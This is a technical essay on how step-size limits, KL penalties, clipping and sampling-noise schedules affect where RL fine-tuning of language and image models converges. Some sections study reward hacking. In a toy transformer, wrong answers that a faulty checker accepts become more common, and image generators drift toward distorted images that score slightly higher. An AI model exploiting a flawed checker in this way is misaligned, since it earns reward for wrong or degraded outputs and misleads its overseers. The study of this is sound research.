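Like the extra penalty in Kimi's update, nearly every limit on update size disappears once the policy stops changing. In *Mirror Learning*, Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022) prove that training reaches the highest possible expected reward under a wide class of such limits, including PPO's clipping rule. But their proof assumes exact updates, and in several experiments with real updates, limiting update size changed the result.

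### What mirror learning proves

For a single prompt, each update in the framework picks the policy π that maximizes

E[A_t] − D(π, π_t)

within an allowed region around the last policy π_t. A_t(y) is the advantage of response y under π_t, and the expectation runs over responses from π. The penalty D, which the paper calls the *drift*, has to meet two conditions. It is never negative and equals zero when π = π_t, and its gradient is also zero there. It doesn't have to be convex or to measure a distance. The allowed region must contain every policy close enough to π_t and must change continuously with π_t. When one action affects the next, the samples must also cover every situation the agent can meet. *SeeUPO* (2026), which applies the framework to language-model agents, relies on conditions of the same kind.

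Each update then raises the expected reward by at least the update's drift, and the expected reward converges to its maximum. Training can't stop at a policy π_t if another policy has a higher expected reward. A small enough move towards the better policy would raise the expected advantage by more than the drift, because the advantage grows in proportion to the size of the move, while the drift is flat at π_t and grows more slowly. A reference penalty doesn't qualify as a drift because its gradient at π_t is zero only if π_t is the reference. It can therefore stop a run short of the maximum reward.

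PPO's clipped objective fits the framework. Write ρ(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_t(y). The objective equals the expected advantage minus the average, over responses from π_t, of

max(0, (ρ(y) − clip(ρ(y))) · A_t(y))

where clip moves a ratio outside the clipping range to the nearest limit. The term is zero as long as all ratios stay inside the range, so it meets both conditions.

The theorem doesn't cover PPO's other version, which raises or lowers the weight on the KL penalty after each update, because the jumps in the weight make the drift discontinuous. Kuba and colleagues suggest that this is why that version did worse. But the penalty and its gradient are zero at π_t whatever the weight, so the theorem's not covering this version isn't evidence that adjusting the weight changes where training ends.

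The theorem also applies only to the final reward. When several policies earn the maximum reward, a run may approach any of them, and the drift can influence which one.

### Where real runs depart from the theorem

The proof assumes that each update finds the exact maximum over all possible policies, using the true advantage of every response. In practice, agents estimate the objective from sample averages and improve a neural network by gradient ascent, as *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes. Step limits can therefore affect the result in several ways.

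Because training learns from sampled responses, a setting that slows it can also affect where it ends. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 responses contain no correct answer. A response that becomes too rare to appear in the samples earns no more reward, so a limit that slows the fall in its probability can decide whether the model learns it.

When training reuses a batch for several gradient steps, every step after the first uses advantages computed for an earlier version of the policy. All prompts also share the network's weights, so an update that stays within the limit on the sampled responses can still change the responses to other prompts by any amount.

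Clipping doesn't even bound the change on the sampled responses. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses with advantages of 1 and −1, and the clipping range is 0.2. The objective rises until the better response has a probability of 0.6 and is flat from there up to 1. A probability of 1 therefore scores the same as 0.6, and a policy that overshoots gets no gradient back toward 0.6. The optimizer's momentum or the updates for other prompts can easily carry it past the limit. Kuba and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 which found that PPO exceeds its intended limits in practice. A KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy does pull the policy back, and more strongly the further it has moved.

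### Removing the penalty on the last policy

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty towards the policy that had generated the samples. There was no separate reference model. The models were small transformers trained from scratch to reverse sequences drawn from a two-token vocabulary, with a reward only if the whole output was right. A random guess succeeds 0.8% of the time at length 7 and 0.1% at length 10. The standard GRPO runs used clipping and the KL penalty, with a weight (1/η) of 0.04. The table gives the share of wrong outputs at the end of training, with 8 responses per prompt.

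| Method | Length 7 | Length 8 | Length 9 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| GRPO without the penalty | 66.6% | 92.5% | over 95% | over 95% |
| Target policy optimization | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |

In the runs without the penalty, the error rose during training, so more steps would probably not have closed the gap. These runs still used PPO-style clipping, which evidently wasn't enough to keep the policy near its samples.

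Reusing batches is the likely cause, and GRPO's results were erratic when Kaddour varied the number of passes over each batch. With 32 responses per prompt and sequences of length 8, its final error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen. In the exact theory, extra passes only bring each update closer to its full solution.

In another test, Kaddour left out every group in which all responses had the same reward, and GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. These groups have zero advantages, but after the first pass over a batch they still contribute the penalty's pull back towards the sampling policy. Khatri and colleagues got a better result by leaving out the same kind of group, but their runs had no KL penalty.

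Kaddour's own method, target policy optimization (TPO), uses standardized rewards to solve the proximal update exactly for the sampled responses, then trains the network to match that solution. On a reversal task that TPO learned quickly, Kaddour varied the weight on the last policy from 0.25 to 4. The steps needed to reach 1% error ranged from 67 to 260, but the final error stayed between 0% and 1.0%. So when each update came close to its exact solution, the step size did behave as a pace setting.

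Removing the last policy from TPO's target pushed the error above 99% at length 10. Besides lifting a limit on step size, this change makes the target depend only on the rewards. In a group of eight different responses with one correct, the target gives the correct one a probability of 75%, however certain the policy already is. The full method instead multiplies the odds of the correct response by about 21 at every update, and the gains accumulate.

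In tests on language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, TPO matched GRPO on grade-school math, at 85–87%. On a graph-colouring task, TPO scored about 0.96, while GRPO stayed near zero on one of the two models. But the description of these runs mentions a KL penalty only for the math task. If the GRPO runs on graph colouring had none, the same instability may explain part of TPO's lead there.

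### The clipping range and the loss of variety

Clipping affects rare tokens most. With a range of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability at 1.2% if it started at 1%, while a token at 90% can go to 100%. If the policy rises to the limit in every round, the rare token takes 22 rounds to reach 50%. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and this asymmetry can contribute to *entropy collapse*, in which the policy concentrates on a few responses and stops exploring. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises only the upper limit, to 0.28, which cuts the 22 rounds to 16.

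When Khatri and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit in the DAPO loss, the fitted ceiling of the training curve first rose and then fell. They write that the limit "governs the asymptotic error itself", although in theory it should affect only the pace of training.

The clipping limit hardly mattered with a different loss, CISPO, where raising the cap from 4 to 8 made no significant difference. CISPO caps the weight that corrects for samples from an older version of the model, but every token still contributes to the gradient, whereas DAPO drops the gradient of a clipped token. This suggests that DAPO's limit matters because it determines which tokens the model learns from, although the two losses also differ in other ways.

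Entropy predicted the results poorly. It fell in all the runs that Khatri and colleagues tracked, and it fell almost identically with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses, even though the larger batch did much better on separate tests.

Measures that protect entropy directly can help or hurt. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested an entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards the base model on two sets of math problems. On problems that the base model solved 30–60% of the time, using both gave the highest reward. On problems that it solved at most about 6% of the time, both terms made training unstable, and leaving them out gave a higher reward. Cheng and colleagues explain that entropy collapse is the main danger on easy problems, while on hard problems an entropy bonus can make entropy and response length grow out of control. Their final recipes turn the two terms on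 or off together, so the final runs can't isolate the effect of either one.

### Choosing among equally good responses

Many reasoning recipes set β = 0. If the checker also gives every correct response a reward of 1, the objective has the same value for a model that always writes the same correct solution as for one that writes a thousand different correct solutions.

The tilted distribution keeps the reference's odds between responses with equal rewards, so as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the reference restricted to correct responses. At β = 0, the objective doesn't favor this policy over others that give only correct responses, so the starting point and the optimizer's path determine which policy training reaches. Exact mirror-descent steps from the reference still lead to the restricted reference, but ordinary gradient steps do not.

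Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the formula for a policy stored as a table of logits. If two responses to a prompt both earn full reward, and V is the total probability of all responses that do, then under small gradient steps

d/dt log(π_1/π_2) = (π_1 − π_2)(1 − V)

The more likely correct response keeps gaining probability relative to the other until V reaches 1. Suppose the starting policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The value of exp(−θ), where θ is a response's logit, falls at the same rate for both correct responses. The difference between the two values therefore stays constant while the smaller one approaches zero, and the response that starts at 0.3 eventually takes all the probability.

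| Success rate | Exact steps | Small gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | (0.01, 0.59, 0.40) | (0.01, 0.82, 0.17) |
| 99.9% | (0.001, 0.60, 0.40) | (0.001, 0.93, 0.07) |
| Limit | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | (0, 1, 0) |

The success rate hardly changes between the first two rows, but the gradient run loses more than half of its remaining variety, which a team watching only the success rate would miss.

### Does training stay close to the base model?

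The formula seems to conflict with a theorem in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). According to the theorem, policy gradient without any penalty converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, provided that rewards are right-or-wrong and regularity conditions hold. In the table, that policy is (0, 0.6, 0.4).

The two results describe different updates. *RL's Razor* treats training as two alternating steps. The first goes to the last policy restricted to correct responses, which is what sampling from that policy and keeping only the correct responses would give. The second goes to the nearest policy that the network can represent. If the network can represent every distribution, one round is enough to reach the restricted reference. Small gradient steps take another route, but they don't end up much farther from the start in KL. At a success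 rate of 99%, the gradient run in the table is 0.76 nats from the start, compared with 0.64 for exact steps.

Reinforcement learning stayed closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. They compared GRPO, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning over dozens of hyperparameter settings. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much of theirs.

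Shenfeld and colleagues found that the loss of old skills tracked the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. They used KL(π_0 || π), with the base model first, the reverse of the usual penalty. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting for the language models and 96% in a small image experiment, where a network had to identify a digit as even or odd and could answer with any digit of the same parity.

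Training on the model's own samples, rather than learning from wrong answers, appears to keep it close to where it started. On the science task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers stayed about as close as GRPO did. Another method also learned from wrong answers but took all its examples from outside the model, and it drifted as supervised training did.

Reinforcement learning ends closer to the base network than ordinary supervised training does, but the digit experiment suggests that it doesn't find the closest solution. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that reach 100% accuracy with the least KL divergence from the base network. Supervised training on those labels preserved more of the old skill than reinforcement learning did, which implies that it ended closer to the base network if forgetting depends on the divergence, as they argue.

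### When a wrong answer earns full reward

If a checker accepts a wrong answer, the objective rewards it as much as a right one, so the choice among equally rewarded responses affects safety. Li and colleagues studied this case in a transformer with 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. The model answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing among 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong string, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong string. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems.

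At the optimum for any positive β, this share stays at 12.8%, because right and wrong accepted answers have the same reward. Training without a penalty lowered it to 2.5% when each wrong string worked on only one problem. When the same string worked on all 64 problems, the share rose to 16.0% on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

The result depends on how many problems share the string because all the problems train the same weights. Training on a problem that rejects a string lowers the string's probability, including on problems that accept it. If every problem accepts the string, this downward pressure is absent. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the string had almost no effect.

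The learning rate also changed the outcome. With the same string accepted everywhere, the wrong share rose by an average of 3 percentage points at a rate of 0.001 and 60 points at 0.003. Runs at both rates earned nearly the maximum reward from the checker, so incomplete training at the lower rate does not explain the difference. The choice of optimizer mattered even more. The main runs used Adam, which adapts the step for each parameter, and ended with a true accuracy of 84%. With plain gradient descent, true accuracy fell from 44% before training to zero.

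In one setting, where each problem had a different wrong string, raising the reference penalty β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty restored the base model's mix of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepts. Based on the formula for the optimum, accuracy would be roughly 0.87 if the model gave only accepted answers, in the base model's proportions. The rest of the loss comes from answers the checker rejects, which the model still sometimes gives at β = 0.3.

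By the same calculation, a very small β would also end near 0.87 if training ran to convergence and the network could represent the optimum. Setting β to zero therefore leads to a different model than letting it shrink toward zero, with a gap of about 11 points in accuracy here. The accuracy ranking reverses when training would otherwise amplify the wrong answer. In the runs at the higher learning rate, most accepted answers ended up wrong, so a return to the base model's 12.8% would have been a large improvement.

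The size of these effects may be different in real language models. The researchers planted the wrong answers during supervised training, and each shared mistake was the same string wherever it appeared. Wrong answers from large models vary more, and it is harder to measure how they affect each other across prompts.

### Ceilings in training curves

The S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fit to the pass rate R after C GPU-hours is

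R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. The table gives the fitted values for ScaleRL, the recipe the team assembled from the best options, and for versions with one change each. The standard version trains an 8-billion-parameter model on batches of 768 responses, with 16 responses per problem.

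| Version | A | C_mid | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| 8 responses per problem | 0.585 | 2,542 | 2.44 |
| 32 responses per problem | 0.595 | 2,936 | 2.07 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

According to the formula, the standard version has made 97% of its eventual gain after 16,000 GPU-hours, while the version with longer responses has made only 66%. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

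The effect of other choices depended on the starting recipe. When the team added one option at a time to an early version, CISPO raised the ceiling well above DAPO's, and leaving out groups with equal rewards also raised it. When they removed one option at a time from the finished recipe, all the ceilings stayed within the error margin of 0.02, and the options differed mainly in efficiency. To compare efficiency, they refitted the curves with a common average ceiling, which turned any small difference in ceilings into a difference in steepness. Their conclusions about PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the sampling machines as soon as they are ready, are also inconsistent. In the main text they report a ceiling similar to that of ordinary batched sampling, but in an appendix they write that the choice shifts the ceiling.

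A fitted ceiling can differ from the optimum of the training objective. Without a reference penalty, every policy that always answers the training problems correctly is optimal, but a ceiling of 0.61 on held-out problems is far below perfect accuracy. The gap can come from problems the network can't learn, solutions that don't generalize, answers that exceed the length limit, and progress too slow to detect. A setting that reduces any of these effects can raise the ceiling without changing the objective's optimum. Conversely, a very weak reference penalty could change which correct solutions the model prefers without changing the pass rate.

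The ceiling also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 1.0. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling fell to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, which makes it the better forecasting tool, but it would still miss a slow rise later in the run. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that a higher score can reflect a higher ceiling, better efficiency or a change in measurement.

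In a later study, Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models to find the best way to divide a sampling budget between problems per batch, responses per problem and updates. With 32 problems per batch, runs with few responses per problem improved quickly but levelled off lower than runs with more. The best number of responses grew with the budget, up to 512 on the easier problems. Khatri and colleagues had found little difference between 8 and 32 responses, but they kept the total batch fixed by reducing the number of problems. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, more responses meant a larger batch, and a larger batch had also raised the ceiling in ScaleRL.

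The best learning rate depends on the batch size. At 8,192 responses per batch, Cheng and colleagues got the best results by raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, to about 2.8 times its value at 1,024. Training was slower when they left the rate unchanged and unstable when they raised it in proportion to the batch size. A comparison of batch sizes at a single learning rate therefore also reflects how well that rate suits each size.

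## Diffusion and flow models: sampling noise and the KL penalty

Image generators have a setting that language models lack, which is how much fresh noise to add during sampling. *Diffusion models* and *flow models* start from random noise and turn it into an image over many steps. At each step, a neural network receives the current noisy image and predicts the direction in which to change it. The sampler can follow these predictions exactly, so that the starting noise determines the image, or it can add fresh noise at every step, which the network then corrects for. With a well-trained network and small steps, both methods produce the same distribution of images. But during fine-tuning with a KL penalty, the amount of added noise helps decide which model training converges to.

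### Why the penalty adds up over steps

The objective used so far compares how likely the policy and the reference are to give a response. This is easy to compute for a language model, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. An image model can reach the same image along countless paths, and no one can add up all their probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams therefore either leave out the KL penalty or apply it to the whole path from noise to image.

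The KL divergence between two models' path distributions is easy to compute when the sampler adds noise. Each step then draws the next image from a normal distribution around a mean that the network calculates, and the reference model gives a different mean with the same spread. The KL divergence for that step is the squared distance between the means, divided by twice the noise variance. Adding these terms over all steps and averaging over sampled paths gives the divergence between the path distributions. Anil and colleagues note that this is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of final images, since two models can reach the same images by different paths.

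### The starting noise acts like part of the prompt

Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Adjoint Matching* that replacing one divergence with a larger one can change the form of the optimum as well as strengthen the penalty.

Write x_0 for the starting noise and x_1 for the final image. Fine-tuning changes the steps but not the distribution of x_0, which stays a standard normal. For each starting noise, training therefore solves a separate KL-regularized problem, just as it does for each prompt, and the solution is a separate tilted distribution:

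p*(x_1 | x_0) = p_ref(x_1 | x_0) exp(r(x_1)/β) / Z(x_0)

Averaging over the starting noise gives the distribution of final images:

p*(x_1) = p_ref(x_1) exp(r(x_1)/β) · E[ 1/Z(x_0) | x_1 ]

The expectation is over the starting noises from which the reference would have produced x_1. If Z is the same for every x_0, the last factor is a constant and the result is the tilted distribution. Otherwise, images that come from promising starting noises, where Z is large, are less likely than they would be under the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the *initial value function bias*, because −log Z(x_0) is the optimal value of their control problem at the start of the path.

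The three-response example shows how large the effect is. Suppose the responses are now images with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the starting noise comes in two equally common kinds. The table uses β = 1.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, first kind of noise | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reference, second kind of noise | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reference overall | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
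| Optimum with the path penalty | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Tilted distribution | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

A smaller β does not remove the bias. As β goes to zero, the first kind of noise always gives image 2 and the second always gives image 3, so the best image appears half the time, whereas the tilted distribution would give it every time.

If sampling adds no noise after the start, the starting noise x_0 fully determines the image x_1. Each tilted distribution then covers a single image, so the penalized optimum is the reference model, whatever the reward. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) likewise notes that the bias is largest when the starting noise and the image are strongly linked.

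### A noise schedule that removes the bias

The bias disappears if the final image is independent of the starting noise x_0, because Z is then the same for every x_0. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a process *memoryless*. It requires adding enough fresh noise during sampling to remove all dependence on x_0.

Let t run from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. Many flow models learn from noisy images of the form (1−t)x_0 + t·x_1. For these models, the memoryless schedule of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues sets the noise level to

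σ(t) = √( 2(1−t)/t )

The noise level is infinite at t = 0, about 4.2 at t = 0.1 and 1.4 at t = 0.5, and it falls to zero at the end. The early noise randomizes the starting point, and the late steps add little enough noise to leave a clean image.

A case with one number per image shows how the schedule affects the endpoint. Suppose the number has a standard normal distribution under the reference, and the reward rises linearly with it. If the correlation between x_0 and x_1 is ρ, the optimum under the path penalty is the tilted distribution for a weight of β/(1−ρ²). The noise level therefore rescales the penalty:

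| Noise level during fine-tuning | Correlation of start and image | Effective penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 throughout | 0.97 | 16β |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.82 | 3.1β |
| 1 throughout | 0.46 | 1.3β |
| Memoryless schedule | 0 | β |

By the fixed-point test, the noise schedule is an endpoint setting. Two teams with the same reward, reference and β can converge to different models because one adds less noise during training. With a linear reward, a team could correct for this by lowering β, but the three-image example shows that in general no value of β does. In a one-dimensional flow model from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, constant noise led to distorted distributions, while the memoryless schedule led to the tilted one.

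### What the theorem covers

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove a necessary and sufficient condition for a schedule to be memoryless, and many schedules meet it. They also prove that the schedule above is the only one in the family that allows a team to fine-tune with noise, switch to any other noise level afterwards and still sample from the tilted distribution. The switch is useful because most users of flow models generate images without adding noise, since this takes fewer steps.

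The reason is a property that *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes for diffusion models, which generate images by exactly reversing a process that gradually adds noise to real ones. Tilting the distribution of final images doesn't change how noise is added to each one, so the tuned network is the same one that pretraining on the tilted distribution would have produced, and it works with any sampler. With a non-memoryless schedule, the tuned model's half-finished images don't match noised versions of its final images, and the usual conversion between samplers fails. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* describes a model tuned this way as locked to its schedule.

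Some older diffusion samplers already add the right amount of noise. DDPM, the original sampler for denoising diffusion models, is memoryless in the limit of small steps. The noise schedule needs changing mainly for flow models and the DDIM sampler, which usually run without added noise.

Both results assume infinitely small steps, a perfectly pretrained base model and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also cover only models that start from random noise. *Tilted Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026) studies bridge models, which start from a given source sample and generally aren't memoryless. For these models, the reward alone doesn't generally produce the tilted distribution. The results also don't cover every way of training towards a tilt. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) describes a "thermodynamic" formulation that works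 with any noise schedule, but methods of this kind were designed for problems where a formula for the target is available at every noise level, not for those where only a pretrained network is available.

Rejection sampling avoids the problem in another way. Anil and colleagues recall that if a program accepts each image from the reference model with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, the accepted images follow the tilted distribution exactly. Ordinary training on those images then moves the model towards that distribution. Because the program selects finished images, the sampling noise no longer affects the target. When β is small, however, the program discards most images unless the reference model's images often score close to r_max.

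### Practical objections to memoryless noise

No program can add infinite noise, and even large finite amounts cause problems. *Are we really tilting?* (2026), a study of methods that steer a model towards high rewards while it samples, reports that practitioners use other schedules because the memoryless one is numerically unstable near t = 0. It also calculates that, when the images are normally distributed, these other schedules move the mean too little towards the reward and leave the spread too large. The path penalty has the same effect in fine-tuning. If the reference is a standard normal, the reward is −(x−1)², β = 1 and ρ² = 0.5, the mean moves to 0.5 instead of 0.67, and the variance falls to 0.375 instead of 0.333.

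In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) train without sampling noise. They penalize changes to the network's predicted direction instead of a KL divergence, which would be infinite without that noise. They acknowledge that this does not lead to the tilted distribution, but report that training this way converges much faster because it avoids the extreme noise at the start. They also train only the last few steps of the path, which cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds on the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2-Klein. The strength and shape of their penalty still affect the endpoint, but the formula π_ref exp(r/β) no longer predicts it.

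One compromise is to keep the shape of the memoryless schedule but reduce the noise. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the variance σ² by a constant between 0 and 1 to stabilize training, and proves that the process remains memoryless. But the proof relies on the infinite noise at t = 0, and a smaller constant makes the correlation with the starting point decay more slowly. In the one-number example, if the noise begins only at t = 0.1, the full schedule leaves a correlation of 0.11 between the start and the image, and the effective weight is 1.01β. With a quarter of the variance, the correlation is about 0.58 and the effective weight about 1.5β. The scaled schedule also loses the guarantee for sampling without noise after fine-tuning.

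### The noise level in Flow-GRPO

The best-known application of GRPO to flow models uses a schedule of this scaled kind. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open text-to-image model, with 24 images per prompt. GRPO needs varied samples, so they added noise during training, at a level of

σ(t) = a √( (1−t)/t )

In this notation, the schedule from *Adjoint Matching* is a = √2. Liu and colleagues used a = 0.7, which gives about a quarter of the noise variance. They trained with only 10 steps per image, and used 40 steps and no noise for the evaluation images they show. Even a fully converged run would therefore not be guaranteed to sample from the tilted distribution.

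Liu and colleagues treat a as a setting for exploration. With a = 0.1, the reward on a text-drawing task rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up training, values up to 1 brought no further benefit, and still more noise ruined the images and made training fail. On this evidence a is a pace setting, but it also changes the strength of the penalty. By their formula for the KL divergence at each step, a given change in the network's prediction costs an amount proportional to

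(a/2 + 1/a)²

This factor is 101 at a = 0.1, 3.2 at a = 0.7 and 2 at a = √2, its minimum. The same β therefore penalizes a given change about 32 times as heavily at a = 0.1 as at a = 0.7. If the penalty was on in this test, it may have caused some of the slow progress at low noise, rather than a lack of exploration.

### Is the penalty the same as stopping early?

Gao and colleagues likened the effect of a KL penalty in language models to early stopping. Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for image models, writing that the two are "not empirically equivalent". They trained SD3.5-M on two automatically checked tasks. GenEval tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and the text task tests whether a sign in the image has the right words. They then measured quality on other prompts. In the table, DeQA scores technical image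 quality, and ImageReward and PickScore predict human preferences.

| Run | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

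The runs with a KL penalty needed longer training, but they reached nearly the same task scores and kept the original model's quality. Liu and colleagues also trained on PickScore itself. In those runs, the penalty hardly changed the quality scores, but without it the images converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures.

Under exact updates, runs with and without a penalty pass through the same tilted distributions, so two models with equal reward would also have equal quality. The results contradict this if the scores are precise enough to show that the rewards are equal. That is doubtful near the top of the scale, where a run can keep changing its images while its score barely moves. The table gives one set of scores for each run, whereas early stopping would choose the best checkpoint from the run without a penalty. The decisive comparison would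 use that run's checkpoint from when its score first approached 0.95. If those images were already distorted, the penalty would have changed the path and not only how far the run went along it.

### How a small penalty changes the images but not the score

When the reward is nearly saturated, models with similar average rewards can still differ greatly. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the reference model draws a wrong image 37% of the time, a natural and correct one 60% of the time, and a distorted but correct one 3% of the time. The checker scores wrong images 0, while natural ones average 0.95 and distorted ones 0.99. The distorted images score higher because objects are slightly easier to detect against a blurred background. The table shows the tilted distribution for several penalty weights.

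| β | Share of distorted images | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.953 |
| 0.04 | 12% | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 73% | 0.979 |
| Towards 0 | 100% | 0.990 |

All four weights practically eliminate the wrong image, because a reward difference of 0.95 is large compared with β. The two correct images differ in reward by only 0.04, so β determines which of them the model draws. From the first row to the last, the reward rises by less than 0.04, but the images change almost completely.

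If the two correct images scored the same, any positive β would keep the reference's ratio of 20 to 1. Without a penalty, the balance between them would depend on the optimizer's path, as it does among equally rewarded answers in language models. Both mechanisms can produce the pattern in the Flow-GRPO results. The same β can preserve quality with one checker and not with another, because the outcome depends on how strongly the checker favours flawed images.

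*dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of model, FUDOKI, which builds an image from 576 discrete tokens and revises them over several steps. Runs with β = 0 and β = 0.01 both reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps, with similar curves along the way. On other prompts, the run with the penalty scored significantly higher on most quality measures.

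Here, unlike in Flow-GRPO, the penalty did not slow training. This may be because the KL estimate printed in dFlowGRPO uses the ratio of the current policy to the policy that generated the samples, not to the reference. Such a penalty pulls towards the last policy and does not change the fixed points. The formula also averages the log-ratios over all tokens before computing the penalty, so changes of opposite sign cancel and weaken it. If the code follows the printed formula, the penalty affected only the pace of training but still improved the images in a finite run. If the formula is a misprint and the code uses the reference, the result supports the saturated-reward explanation. Image quality without a penalty also held up better than in Flow-GRPO, with five of the six quality measures improving in the main GenEval run, which had no penalty.

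### GARDO's comparison at equal steps

A third study appears to contradict both of these results. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned SD3.5-M on GenEval and text drawing, but compared the methods after the same number of steps. The table measures quality with HPSv3, a model that predicts human preferences. Every run except the one marked "normalized" either omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation or uses the team's own method.

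| Run | GenEval, 2,000 steps | HPSv3 | Text, 600 steps | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.58 | 9.70 |
| β = 0, normalized | 0.95 | 6.73 | 0.93 | 8.11 |
| β = 0 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 0.92 | 8.32 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 0.91 | 9.22 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.92 | 9.75 |

He et al. argued that images for the same prompt often get almost identical rewards, so normalizing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences. In both tasks, removing the normalization raised quality by about 0.2 and lowered the task score by 0.01. The images were still clearly worse than before training, so normalization explains only a small part of the damage.

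The KL penalty had a much larger effect. With β = 0.01, the model kept its image quality but scored 13 points lower on GenEval than it did without the penalty. He and colleagues conclude that a fixed reference slows learning and also holds the policy back from new solutions. The first effect concerns the pace of training and the second its endpoint.

### A different endpoint or an unfinished run?

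Under the formula for the tilted distribution, 0.81 is unlikely to be the true endpoint. At β = 0.01, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of a perfect image over one that scores zero by exp(100). If the reference model draws a prompt correctly once in a hundred attempts, raising that to every attempt takes only 4.6 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.046 in reward. The bias from the starting noise hardly changes this, unless some starting noises almost completely rule out a correct image.

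A real network may still end at a lower score, because it can't change the probabilities of images one by one. Correcting an object may also alter the background and style, and the penalty counts every change. At β = 0.01, raising the score from 0.81 to 0.95 improves the objective only if it adds less than 14 nats to the KL divergence between the paths. Side effects like these could push the increase past that limit.

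He and colleagues also report a longer run with a different algorithm, DiffusionNFT. With β = 0.04, its GenEval score rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, so longer training closed most of the initial gap to the 0.94 of the run without a penalty. HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 over those steps but stayed far above the 5.66 of the run without a penalty after 400 steps. The Flow-GRPO result is consistent with this, since longer training with β = 0.04 reached 0.95. The difference in β is smaller than it looks, because Flow-GRPO normalizes by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If that is about 0.25, its β of 0.04 is equivalent to 0.01 without normalization.

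This evidence favours an unfinished run as the main explanation for the gap at 2,000 steps. The object-counting test can't settle the question, because both explanations predict higher accuracy for smaller β. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 0.41 for β = 0.04, 0.56 for β = 0.01 and 0.77 for β = 0.

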